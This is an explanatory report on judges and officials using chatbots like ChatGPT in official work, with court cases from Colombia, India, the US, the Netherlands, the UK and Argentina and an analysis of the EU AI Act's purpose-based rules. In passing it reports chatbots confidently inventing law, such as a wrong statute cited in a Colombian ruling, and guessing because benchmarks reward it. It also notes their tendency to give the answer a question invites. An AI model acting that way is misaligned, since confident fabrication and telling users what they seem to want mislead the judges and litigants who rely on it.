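# Judges and officials using general-purpose chatbots: reported cases, court rules, and the limits of regulating AI by intended purpose

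## What is informal official use of chatbots, and what is purpose-based regulation?

Judges, police officers and civil servants in many countries use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in their official work, often without their superiors' approval. Informal official use is the use of a chatbot for official work when the institution has not procured, assessed or approved it for that task.

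Informal official use of chatbots raises a legal problem because of how legislators regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on the technology, bases most of its duties on what a system is for. This approach, called purpose-based regulation, suits a product that a company sells for one stated job, but an official can use a general-purpose chatbot for almost any task.

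### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with its user. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. The chatbot writes an answer by repeating this prediction, adding each result to the text until the answer is complete. This process does not involve looking anything up. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which helps, but they still write the answer by prediction. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, describes a chatbot's output as "the most likely combination of words" and not necessarily the most accurate answer. People still treat chatbots as reference works. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford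 University objects to the assumption that they are a "lookup engine for American English".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots' invented facts to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text and picks up whatever the text repeats. Models rarely get spelling or the capitals of countries wrong because both recur often. A private person's birthday may appear once or not at all, and a model can't work it out from the rest of the text. For a simplified case, Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from this stage will invent facts at a rate roughly equal to or higher than the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it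 gives.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise it only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini and so ranked higher, although it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

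The same argument applies to law. The form of a case citation (two names, a year, a volume, a page) appears many times in the training text, while the one case that settles a narrow point about rental deposits may appear once or never. A model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference to a case that doesn't exist. This is a fabricated citation, meaning a case, quotation or source that a chatbot invented and presented as real.

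The wording of a chatbot's answer gives little warning that it is wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five openly downloadable models 142 factual questions and found that 75 percent of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". When the researchers removed a key detail from each question, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered as though the question were complete. The team ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026. The study did not test whether those chatbots are better at signalling doubt.

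### Consumer accounts and institutional accounts

The type of account an official uses affects what happens to the text they type in, but not how the model writes. A consumer chatbot is one that a company offers to the general public. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train its models on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on conversations from business accounts. Paying for an individual account does not by itself change the default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* lists the paid Plus and Pro plans, along with the free one, among the plans that share data by default.

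CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) take a similar approach. CEPEJ is the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice. The Council is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU. CEPEJ warns judges against using "non-official" services, free or paid, and asks that any commercial tool be covered by a contract between the public authority and the supplier. The contract should forbid the supplier from retraining models on court data without express permission, set dates for deleting the data, and specify who is liable for a breach.

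Judges in England and Wales can use both kinds of tool. Their guidance tells them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world. This is more a precaution than a literal description, since the conversation does not appear on a public page, but the company may train on it and the judge no longer controls it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) has also put Microsoft's Copilot Chat on judges' devices. According to the Law Gazette, the data stay secure and private as long as judges log in with their court accounts.

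*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the policy of New York's state courts, where approval by the technology division means that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. This is why the definition of informal official use ends with "for that task". A judge who uses a court-approved chatbot for a task for which nobody has assessed it is still using it informally.

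### Four features of informal use

Informal uses vary widely, mainly in who uses the chatbot, on whose authority, for which task, and whether the official discloses it.

Clerks, interns and judicial assistants may also use chatbots when they research and draft for judges, so a judge can sign a chatbot's words without knowing that anyone used one. Partly for this reason, the guidance for England and Wales covers support staff as well as judges, and it holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. Outside the courts, the user may be a police officer writing a report or a caseworker handling a family's file. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK local government, records participants' accounts of council staff who use ChatGPT "secretly" and paste internal case notes into it, although national guidance for civil servants already warned against entering personal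 data.

Official use of a chatbot is informal unless the institution has approved the tool for the task in hand. An institution may instead ban chatbots, have no policy, or approve a tool only for other tasks. Officials can easily use consumer tools without considering whether they are approved, because opening a website doesn't require a purchase order. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers. In the seven EU countries covered, 65 percent had used generative AI at work, while 19 percent said their organisation had adopted AI. The respondents came from an online panel, which probably attracts keen AI users, so the true gap may be narrower.

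Security researchers call the same habit in any workplace shadow AI, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), following Silic and colleagues, defines as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". The habit matters more in public office because a litigant or benefit claimant cannot take the matter to another provider. A Romanian news report, *Ce se întâmplă dacă judecătorul îți soluționează dosarul cu ajutorul inteligenței artificiale* (Pușcaș, 2026), describes new Council of Europe standards under which judges who use unauthorised AI tools, or who misuse such tools, should be open to discipline.

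Informal uses of chatbots range from language editing, search, summary and drafting to deciding. Most are probably routine. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than 70 percent used generative AI to write emails and more than half used it on documents or reports, while direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession. The harder cases are those where drafting overlaps with deciding. An advisory committee to the New York courts holds that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but may not delegate judgment. However, drafting the reasons for a ruling involves choosing which arguments count, so a judge who accepts a chatbot's draft with few changes has handed over some of the judgment too.

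Disclosure is separate from permission, since a judge may state in a ruling that ChatGPT helped without having approval to use it, or may use an approved tool without telling anyone. Not disclosing AI use is not always a breach. Judges in England and Wales have no general duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, whereas CEPEJ holds that any use of generative AI in drafting decisions must be transparent. Employees in general tend not to disclose their use. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61 percent had avoided revealing that they used AI. This makes the practice hard to count. Undisclosed use is most likely to be discovered when it goes wrong, so serious failures are probably more common among the known cases than in the practice as a whole.

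### Rules that follow the purpose

Purpose-based regulation sets a product's legal requirements according to its intended purpose, meaning the use that the maker states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose two companies sell thermometers with the same sensor, one for checking whether a roast is done and the other for checking whether a child has a fever. In EU law the fever thermometer is a medical device, and its maker has to show that it is accurate and safe before selling it. The maker of the kitchen thermometer has far lighter duties. This arrangement is sensible enough, since makers know which use to test for and kitchen thermometers don't have to meet the requirements for medical devices.

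Purpose-based regulation works less well when a parent puts the kitchen thermometer under a child's tongue. EU product law calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. Professionals also depart from the stated purpose deliberately. In off-label use, for example, doctors use an authorised drug or device for a purpose its authorisation does not cover.

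The AI Act applies the same method to software. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the Act as largely a product-safety framework that sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk. Uses in the top tier are illegal. High-risk systems, one tier below, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. They include systems meant to assist judges with facts and law.

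The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or body, such as a court or a welfare office, that uses the system under its authority in a professional capacity. Routine office work is enough to make someone a deployer. The law firm ULC Legal lists drafting business letters and summarising documents among its typical examples.

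A chatbot fits this scheme badly. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, from a general-purpose AI system built on it, such as ChatGPT. As Gstrein and colleagues point out, general-purpose AI by definition has no specific purpose that would place it in a tier, and the Act contains separate rules for it. A company can test a fever thermometer against fevers, but a chatbot's user chooses the task with each request, long after the sale. Providers can exclude high-risk uses in their terms, and *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that some were already doing so to limit their exposure. Such a clause does not by itself change how the chatbot responds to a judge.

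### One judge, one chatbot, one day

Suppose a judge deciding whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit pastes a finished paragraph of the ruling into a chatbot and asks it to correct the grammar. The chatbot might change "may" to "must", but the judge wrote the original and can compare the two versions in a minute. In the European Commission's published examples of how the AI Act treats court software, a tool made only for proofreading judgments is not high-risk, because it improves work that a person has already done.

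Suppose a judge uploads a case file, two hundred pages of letters and statements, to a chatbot and asks for a summary. The judge might notice an invented sentence, but would have to read the file to discover that the summary left out a tenant's email about damp in the bedroom. A judge who reads the whole file has saved little time. In the Commission's examples, a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence or finds passages in it is not high-risk, while one that picks out the key arguments may be. A chatbot asked for a summary could do any of these things.

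A judge asks a chatbot who should win a case, and it names a winner and gives reasons in the same even tone as its earlier answers. The judge can check any cases it cites. The conclusion is much harder to check, because the judge can compare it only with their own view, which the answer may already have shaped. The Commission classes software that suggests how the law applies to the facts of a case as high-risk, with no exception available.

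The tool and the account were the same all day, and perhaps the conversation was too. The tenant's privacy was most at risk at noon, since on a consumer account the entire file left the court's control, so the stakes did not rise steadily from morning to evening. Nothing marked the change from one kind of request to the next, and a user can go from "summarise the file" to "which side has the better evidence?" in a single line. Three separate products would each have had an intended purpose and matching duties, but the chatbot had whatever purpose its provider wrote down, possibly without judges in mind.

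This report covers what judges, police officers and other officials have done with chatbots, and with what results. It also covers which rules apply to these uses when the law depends first on the purpose the provider stated and the official used the chatbot for a different one.

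## How have judges used chatbots openly in their rulings?

Since early 2023, judges in Colombia, India, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom have written in their rulings that they consulted a chatbot. These cases are unusually well documented because several of the judges quoted both their question and the chatbot's answer. Some judges asked what the law was, some asked what a word meant, and some asked for a fact that nobody had put in evidence. One British tax judge asked only for summaries of documents. How defensible the practice is depends largely on the kind of help the judge asked for.

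### A ruling in Cartagena

In 2022 a mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's therapies and to cover his transport. The insurer refused to waive the fees, arguing that autism was not in itself a mental disability under the exemption rules. She filed a *tutela*, a fast court action in which anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right. A municipal judge ruled for her on 7 December 2022, and a circuit judge upheld the ruling on 30 January 2023 after the insurer appealed.

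The circuit judge's main reasoning was conventional. The insurer had not disproved the family's poverty, so the fees were a barrier to the child's care. He also cited a 2016 case in which Colombia's Constitutional Court had ordered transport and a fee waiver for another autistic boy. Then he announced that he would use AI to "extend the arguments" of his decision. He put four questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and copied the questions and answers into the judgment. The Court reproduced the full exchange when it reviewed his ruling (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, 2024).

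He asked ChatGPT whether an autistic minor is exempt from therapy fees, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases, whether charging the fee is a barrier to health care, and whether the Constitutional Court had decided similar cases favourably. ChatGPT more or less answered yes to each question. For the exemption, it cited Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan that does not govern these fees. It also said that favourable Constitutional Court decisions existed but named none.

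The judge wrote that he had used the chatbot to save drafting time, not to replace his own decision, and that he had checked the information. The ruling still contained the wrong law. The error did not harm the boy, because other rules entitled him to the exemption.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Constitutional Court selects which tutelas to review, and in April 2023 its selection panel did not choose this one. Two of the Court's judges and the national ombudsman urged it to review the case, and a later panel accepted it. The Court then took sworn testimony from the circuit judge, asked universities, civil society groups and OpenAI for their views, and repeated the judge's experiment.

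On 8 March 2024 three members of the Court's staff logged in to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate devices and accounts. One typed the circuit judge's questions as he had written them, another first claimed to be a Colombian labour judge, and the third claimed to be a Colombian law student. The circuit judge had received a plain "yes" on the exemption, but all three staff members got less definite answers. The one who gave no context was told that the rules vary by country. The supposed judge was told that the exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances, and the supposed student got a list of factors and advice to consult a lawyer.

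The Corte Constitucional concluded that the chatbot's answers change over time and with the context the user supplies. Its staff ran each version of the questions only once, more than a year after the original exchange, so the test cannot distinguish the effects of a model update from ordinary randomness. They also accidentally left one question out of the set that was meant to be identical. The test still showed that the judge should not have treated the first answer as settled. Researchers have since tested the stability of newer models far more thoroughly.

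The staff also asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision. It answered no, and the Court took this as a sign that the tool knows its limits. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates statements about its own limits by predicting text, as it does any other statement. The same product had also told the Cartagena judge that a tutela like the one before him would probably succeed.

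The legal issue was whether a judge or ChatGPT had decided the case. Colombia's constitution guarantees a "natural judge", a competent judge whom the law designated in advance, and the Court held that this judge must be human. A ruling made by an AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid. A judge also breaches due process by letting AI replace their reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence or writing reasons. Even a judge who does the reasoning can breach due process by failing to notice that their reasons include something the AI invented.

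The Court found no breach in Cartagena and held the ruling valid. The circuit judge had stated his thesis, the applicable law, the precedent and his solution before he turned to ChatGPT, and he testified that he had already decided by then. The Court still called his use of the tool improper. It found that he had protected the family's privacy by typing in no names or medical records, but had fallen short on transparency and responsibility. Transparency takes more than announcing the tool and transcribing the exchange. On responsibility, he had included inaccurate law and asked questions aimed at the outcome without giving any context.

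The finding of validity depends heavily on the order of the paragraphs. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and wrote the conventional reasons afterwards could produce an identical document, and the Court's other evidence was mainly the judge's own account. That account is believable here because the 2016 precedent was nearly the same case and supported the same result. In a close case, the order of the text would be very weak evidence that the judge had reasoned first.

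The Corte Constitucional then set twelve criteria for judges who use tools like ChatGPT: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution of human reason, rigorous verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical self-regulation, adherence to shared good practice, continuous monitoring, and suitability for the task. It described transparency in the most detail. Judges must tell the parties that they used AI, explain what qualifies them to use it, describe the system and its limits, and justify why they needed it. They must also disclose the data they used and where the output appears in the decision, and explain all of this in plain terms.

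Responsibility is harder to apply. It is reasonable to require judges to verify what the tool produces. But they must also avoid "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can inspect, and make sure that the training data are recent and relevant to Colombia. Taken literally, these requirements rule out ChatGPT and probably every other commercial chatbot. Yet the Court also wrote that prohibiting AI in the courts would be naive, and it did not reconcile the two positions.

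The Court's distinction between descriptive and normative questions gives judges more practical guidance. A judge may ask a general-purpose tool what autism spectrum disorder is, or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, but must then check the answer. A judge may not ask how to resolve a case, so asking whether judges should grant the tutela was not allowed.

The Court's orders on the child's care went further than those of the lower courts. The insurer had to cover transport to all his medical appointments, not just to certain therapies as before, and had to tell clinics about the fee exemption so that his mother no longer had to argue for it herself. The Court urged all judges to apply the twelve criteria. It also gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, the judiciary's governing council, four months to publish guidance on generative AI, and the council issued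 its rules that December.

In the meantime, the council published a summary of the judgment, which lists four ways a judge can breach their duties when using AI: delegating reasoning that only a judge may do, hiding the use of AI, which weakens the parties' right to contest it, failing to verify its output, and exposing personal data.

### Asking what the law is

In March 2023, two months after the Cartagena ruling, Justice Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court also consulted ChatGPT. In *Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab*, he was considering bail for a man accused in a murder case, and he asked about the jurisprudence on bail when the assailants had acted with cruelty. ChatGPT gave a general answer that judges might be less willing to grant bail, or might set it high, in cases of cruel violence, although the accused is still presumed innocent. Chitkara quoted the answer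 in his order and refused bail. He added that he had cited ChatGPT only to give a broader picture of bail law, that the reference was not an opinion on the merits, and that the trial court should disregard it.

The best defence of both judges is that they treated ChatGPT as a kind of legal commentary. Judges may read textbooks and articles without asking the parties' permission, and nobody thinks they have handed over their decisions by doing so. Both judges had other grounds for their rulings and showed readers exactly what text they had received from ChatGPT. The Cartagena judge told the Corte Constitucional that this text was only "doctrine without scholars".

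The best objection to copying ChatGPT's paragraph on fee exemptions into a ruling is that it had neither an enacting body nor an accountable author. A statute or precedent binds a judge because of where it comes from. A scholar's commentary isn't binding, but a reader can follow the argument, look up the sources and find out whether the author knows the field. If a chatbot's paragraph is right, the judge can cite the law behind it, whereas copying a wrong one, as with Law 1753, puts false law into a judgment. So it's hard to see what the copied text can contribute once the judge has checked it properly.

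The Court allowed judges to use chatbots to find leads, but it worried that searching with a non-specialist tool and then verifying everything could add to their workload. It encouraged the judiciary to build its own specialised system.

### Asking what a word means

American judges often have to decide what a word in a statute or contract means to an ordinary speaker, and they usually consult a dictionary. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested in two concurrences that judges might also consult a chatbot. A concurrence is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result and wants to add something.

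In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (May 2024), a landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline, a child was hurt on it, and the insurer denied that the work counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and then whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's chatbot gave the same answer. The chatbots' answers did not affect the result, because the landscaper lost on other grounds. He had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment.

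In *United States v. Deleon* (September 2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the court had to decide whether this fell under a sentencing rule that adds time if a victim was "physically restrained". Newsom asked three chatbots what the phrase meant, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in wording and length but shared a common core, and he compared the variation to what one would expect from thirty people. The court upheld the longer sentence because its own precedent required it, so the chatbots' answers again did not affect the outcome.

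Newsom argues that language models can help judges find ordinary meaning because they learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing. A model can also interpret "physically restrained" as a single phrase, whereas a judge using a dictionary has to look up each word and combine the definitions. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, also compare models to dictionaries. They note that the question of ordinary meaning is general, since it concerns how people talk and not what the particular parties did or agreed.

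Critics answer that a dictionary has editors and a published method, while a model's user cannot see which texts produced the answer and can change it by rewording the question. They could also say that nobody had a way to check whether a model's interpretations were right, until Arbel and Hoffman recently found one for contracts. Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real agreements and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59 percent, and the models 88 percent.

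This is impressive, but it doesn't measure word meaning. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They also tended to make the same mistakes, so a judge who consults three models gets less independent confirmation than it seems. Newsom's thirty answers have the same weakness if the three chatbots were trained on much the same text.

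### Asking for a fact nobody put in evidence

Courts normally decide facts based on what the parties have proved, except when a fact is so well known that proving it would waste time. Two courts have used ChatGPT in ways that are borderline under that exception.

In a judgment of 7 June 2024, a judge at the Gelderland district court in the Netherlands used ChatGPT to help estimate two figures he needed to calculate damages in a dispute between neighbours. One neighbour had built an extra storey that shaded the other's solar panels, and the panels' owner claimed that they had become 77 percent less profitable, according to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter op weg naar verantwoord gebruik*, a Dutch article on generative AI and the civil courts. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT for his estimate that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average, and for the average price of a kilowatt-hour.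 CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling* also reports both uses. The court published the ruling in late July, and a news report reposted in Practice Source's *Dutch Judge's Use of ChatGPT Prompts Outrage, Disbelief in the Netherlands* described it as apparently the first of its kind in the country.

In the judge's defence, courts often estimate damages, and hiring an expert for a dispute about solar panels could easily cost more than the sum at stake. The figure of 25 to 30 years is also plausible. But the panels were fifteen years old in 2024, so a 25-year life left ten more years of lost electricity and a 30-year life left fifteen, or 50% more. The judge could have written to the owner and the neighbour, since each had a reason to argue for one end of the range and either might have had the manufacturer's data sheet.

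The American case is stranger, because the chatbot appeared on both sides. Niya Ross left her dog in a parked car with the windows slightly open for over an hour on a 98°F (37°C) day, and a trial court convicted her of animal cruelty. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the majority of the D.C. Court of Appeals held that prosecutors must prove a crime with evidence and cannot rely on common knowledge. The court found the evidence insufficient because the government had not shown how hot the car became or that the dog was in distress, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the case.

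Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models* reports that he asked ChatGPT whether it could say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that leaving a dog in those conditions would raise a plain and strong likelihood of harm. Its answer began "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". The judges also discussed an older case, *Long*, which had depended on the value of a car. On that question, ChatGPT's answer was less definite. It said the car was likely worth more than $1,000, but whether that was so beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors.

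Deahl's use of ChatGPT has some merit. The judges disagreed about whether the danger of hot cars is common knowledge, and a model trained on the writing of millions of people is a reasonable place to look for such knowledge. The contrast between its two answers even suggests that ChatGPT can distinguish common knowledge from claims that need proof.

His question, however, included the legal standard. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" describes how convinced a judge or jury must be after hearing the evidence, and ChatGPT had none of the evidence. Chatbots also tend to give the answer a question seems to invite. More fundamentally, the majority's objection holds whatever ChatGPT answers. Even if everyone knows that hot cars are dangerous for dogs, the prosecutors still had to prove that this car was dangerous for this dog. Judge John Howard wrote separately about the risks to courts of judges using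 AI, and noted that his colleagues were following Newsom's example.

### The parties' right to comment

In all these cases, the parties first learned from the ruling that the judge had consulted a chatbot. They could not point out beforehand that Law 1753 was the wrong law, or that the question about the dog assumed its own answer. This would be a problem even if chatbots were as accurate as experts, because parties are entitled to respond to material that may decide their case.

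American judges disagreed about doing their own research before ChatGPT existed. In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), a judge on Utah's Supreme Court researched a word's meaning on his own initiative by searching a large database of texts, and his colleagues criticised this as unfair to the parties. The federal rules of evidence also entitle a party who asks in time to be heard before a court accepts a fact without proof.

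The objection is weakest for legal research, since judges are supposed to know the law and look it up themselves. It is slightly stronger for word meaning. Anyone can repeat Newsom's published queries and challenge them on appeal, but an appeal costs money and may not be available. The Cartagena ruling was itself an appeal decision, and the Constitutional Court reviewed it only after people with influence insisted. For case-specific facts, the objection seems decisive to me.

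Arbel and Hoffman, who otherwise favour judicial use of models, take the same view of a judge who privately runs the parties' contract through one. They compare this to commissioning an expert report that neither side asked for or can cross-examine. They propose that the judge either disclose the intended model, version, prompt and settings to the parties beforehand or give the task to a neutral expert. This would delay small cases, but a judge who finds the delay excessive can always decide without the chatbot.

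### Summarising what the parties wrote

The most cautious open use so far comes from the UK. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, decided by the First-tier Tribunal on 22 August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall ruled on a request for documents from HMRC, the British tax authority, which arose from eleven appeals over capital gains tax and offshore trusts. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The use of AI in legal judgments* (2025) quotes his disclosure: "I have used AI in the production of this decision".

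McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents, but not for legal research. He treated the summaries as first drafts and checked them. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports that he thought the application suited AI because he was deciding it without a hearing and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He also cited a 2024 practice direction that encourages tribunal judges to use available tools to produce decisions quickly. He granted the application in part and ordered HMRC to search further. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK.

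The judiciary supplied the tool and the practice direction encouraged its use, so this was barely informal use. The right to comment also matters less here, because the parties had written or seen the documents and Copilot was not supposed to add anything to them. The remaining risk was that a summary would leave out one of the taxpayers' arguments, which they could have discovered only by noticing that the decision never dealt with it. McNall checked the summaries himself as a safeguard, and the parties had to trust that he had done it well.

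## What happened when judges' undisclosed use came to light?

Parties could check the ChatGPT text that some judges quoted in their rulings, but undisclosed use has mostly come to light by accident. A judge in Argentina left a line of a chatbot's message in a criminal conviction, and two federal judges in the United States issued orders with errors that the lawyers noticed. In the Argentine case, two courts disagreed on whether a ruling can be invalid because nobody can tell how the judge produced its reasons.

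### The line in an Esquel conviction

In November 2023 someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in the province of Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. On 4 June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted a man of the robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from security cameras near the flat. A police officer who had watched it recognised the defendant and a grey Renault Clio like the one he used. A forensic expert could not make a full comparison between the defendant and the man in the images but found the man very similar to him. Three defence witnesses said the defendant had been away at work.

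The defence asked Richeri to exclude the footage and the expert's report. It had never seen formal records of how the police copied the videos, and the expert's report was dated five days after the date the defence had been given for the examination. Richeri rejected both objections in section IV of his ruling, saying the defence had not shown how either irregularity harmed it. A line in Spanish just above the section's heading translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

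The defendant appealed over the evidence and the sentence. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), summarises both sides' arguments in detail, and neither side mentioned the line. The three judges of this chamber, the local criminal appeal court, found it themselves when they turned to Richeri's reasons. One of them, Martín Zacchino, considered whether a subordinate might have written it, but Richeri had none. He also thought that the "neutral" Spanish was typical of a chatbot. (An Argentine would normally write *tenés* where the line has *tienes*.)

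On 15 October 2025 the chamber annulled the conviction on its own initiative. It ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court. At the new trial, the prosecution could not play the videos it had failed to play at the first, and a second conviction could not bring a heavier sentence.

### Why the chamber annulled the conviction

Chubut's directive on generative AI lets judges use it if they check the output, protect personal data and make the decision themselves. Zacchino therefore accepted that the line alone did not invalidate the ruling. His concern was that nobody could tell what Richeri had asked the chatbot to do. Richeri might have written section IV and had the chatbot tidy the prose, or he might have typed in the facts and let it work out the answer. The words "without citations" made it harder to tell, because any sources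 were gone.

Hernán Dal Verme, another of the judges, checked whether Richeri's spoken verdict could fill the gap, but Richeri had said only that he had dealt with the two objections. Dal Verme concluded that reasons of unknown origin amount to bare assertion, which Chubut's code of criminal procedure does not accept as reasons. He also wondered whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier conviction and whether this had influenced its answer.

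Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, thought Richeri had probably delegated the decision. This would breach the natural-judge guarantee, which Colombia's Constitutional Court had also relied on. She said she had found no earlier case of a judge using an AI assistant to develop the reasoning for a decision, although the Colombian court had ruled on the Cartagena judgment more than a year before.

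The chamber could have answered the two objections itself and left the rest of the ruling in place, but Zacchino and Dal Verme explained why it did not. A convicted person in Argentina is entitled to have a second court review the conviction. If a chatbot had answered the objections at trial, the chamber would have been the first court to consider them, and the defendant would have lost that second review.

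### Why the high court reversed

The prosecutors took the case to the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, which ruled on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The judges began with the law on annulment, which allows Chubut's courts to annul a ruling only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Uncertainty about how a judge prepared a ruling does not meet either condition.

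The high court held that an appeal court reviews whether a judge's stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent. A judge's reading, conversations with colleagues and use of software are all part of deliberation, which is secret by law. Judges who had to account for the materials they used or discarded would lose some of their independence. Judges have an official duty to follow the AI directive, but it does not create a new ground for annulment. The chamber should have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who gave the verdict.

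The high court left open whether the conviction was sound and sent the appeal back to a chamber with new members. They must decide the defendant's original complaints and are bound by the high court's view of AI use.

Many accounts of the case stop at the annulment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* reports the annulment, a new judge and an ethics investigation by the high court. It also names ChatGPT as the tool, although Estefanía wrote that the chamber did not know which assistant Richeri had used. By early December 2026, there was no public report of a decision in the new appeal or an outcome of the high court's inquiry.

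According to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), the province's judicial council later shelved a misconduct complaint against him, on 19 November. Three lawyers had accused him of selling litigation courses online, making improper remarks about his superiors on social media and failing to step aside from a case, among other things. The reported charges do not include the AI ruling.

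### Testing the two positions

Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar*, notes that clerks and court officials often draft the rulings judges sign, and that nobody seriously regards this as a breach of the natural-judge guarantee. A clerk has read the file, owes the court confidentiality and can explain a draft to the judge. A chatbot offers none of these safeguards on its own. But the safeguards only make supervision possible, and an overloaded judge may still sign dozens of clerks' drafts unread. In his view, the test should be whether anyone can verify that the judge examined the text critically, whoever or whatever drafted it.

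The chamber was after much the same thing, but its remedy, annulment, catches the wrong people and gives judges more reason to proofread than to think harder. Estefanía admitted that the chamber would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover line. If Richeri had delegated the whole section and then deleted the line, the chamber would have gone on to the ordinary appeal, yet it would have annulled the conviction even if he had used the chatbot only to fix his grammar and forgotten the line.

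The high court's position works better as a general rule. If losing parties could demand a judge's chat history, they could presumably also demand notes and discarded drafts. An appeal court can also review a judge's stated reasons. It can assess, for example, whether missing police records harmed the defence, regardless of who wrote the judge's answer to that question.

In Esquel, however, the high court applied the rule where its main assumption was in doubt. A signature normally shows that the judge adopted the reasons, because judges normally read what they sign. Richeri signed a ruling with a chatbot's covering message in the middle of it. This makes the assumption much weaker, but it doesn't prove that he failed to think, because he may have read section IV carefully in the chat window and pasted it without rereading. The high court wrote that human control must be "real, critical and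 prior" to the ruling, but left open whether Richeri had exercised any.

Its argument from secrecy also has a gap. Secret deliberation shields judges from outside pressure, but a judge who types a draft into a consumer chatbot has already shared part of the deliberation with a company. Nobody established what kind of account Richeri had used. Section IV named a police officer, the expert and the defendant, and the chamber saw no sign that Richeri had removed the names before giving the text to the chatbot.

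The two courts mostly disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. The chamber resolved it in favour of a man facing prison, while the high court followed the ordinary rule that whoever challenges a ruling's validity must show harm. That rule is reasonable when both sides have access to the evidence, but here only Richeri knew what he had asked the chatbot, and neither ruling records any attempt to ask him. Sworn testimony like the Cartagena judge's is hard to verify, but it is better than guessing from one line. The high court's reading of secrecy would probably bar questioning him in an appeal and leave the matter to disciplinary proceedings.

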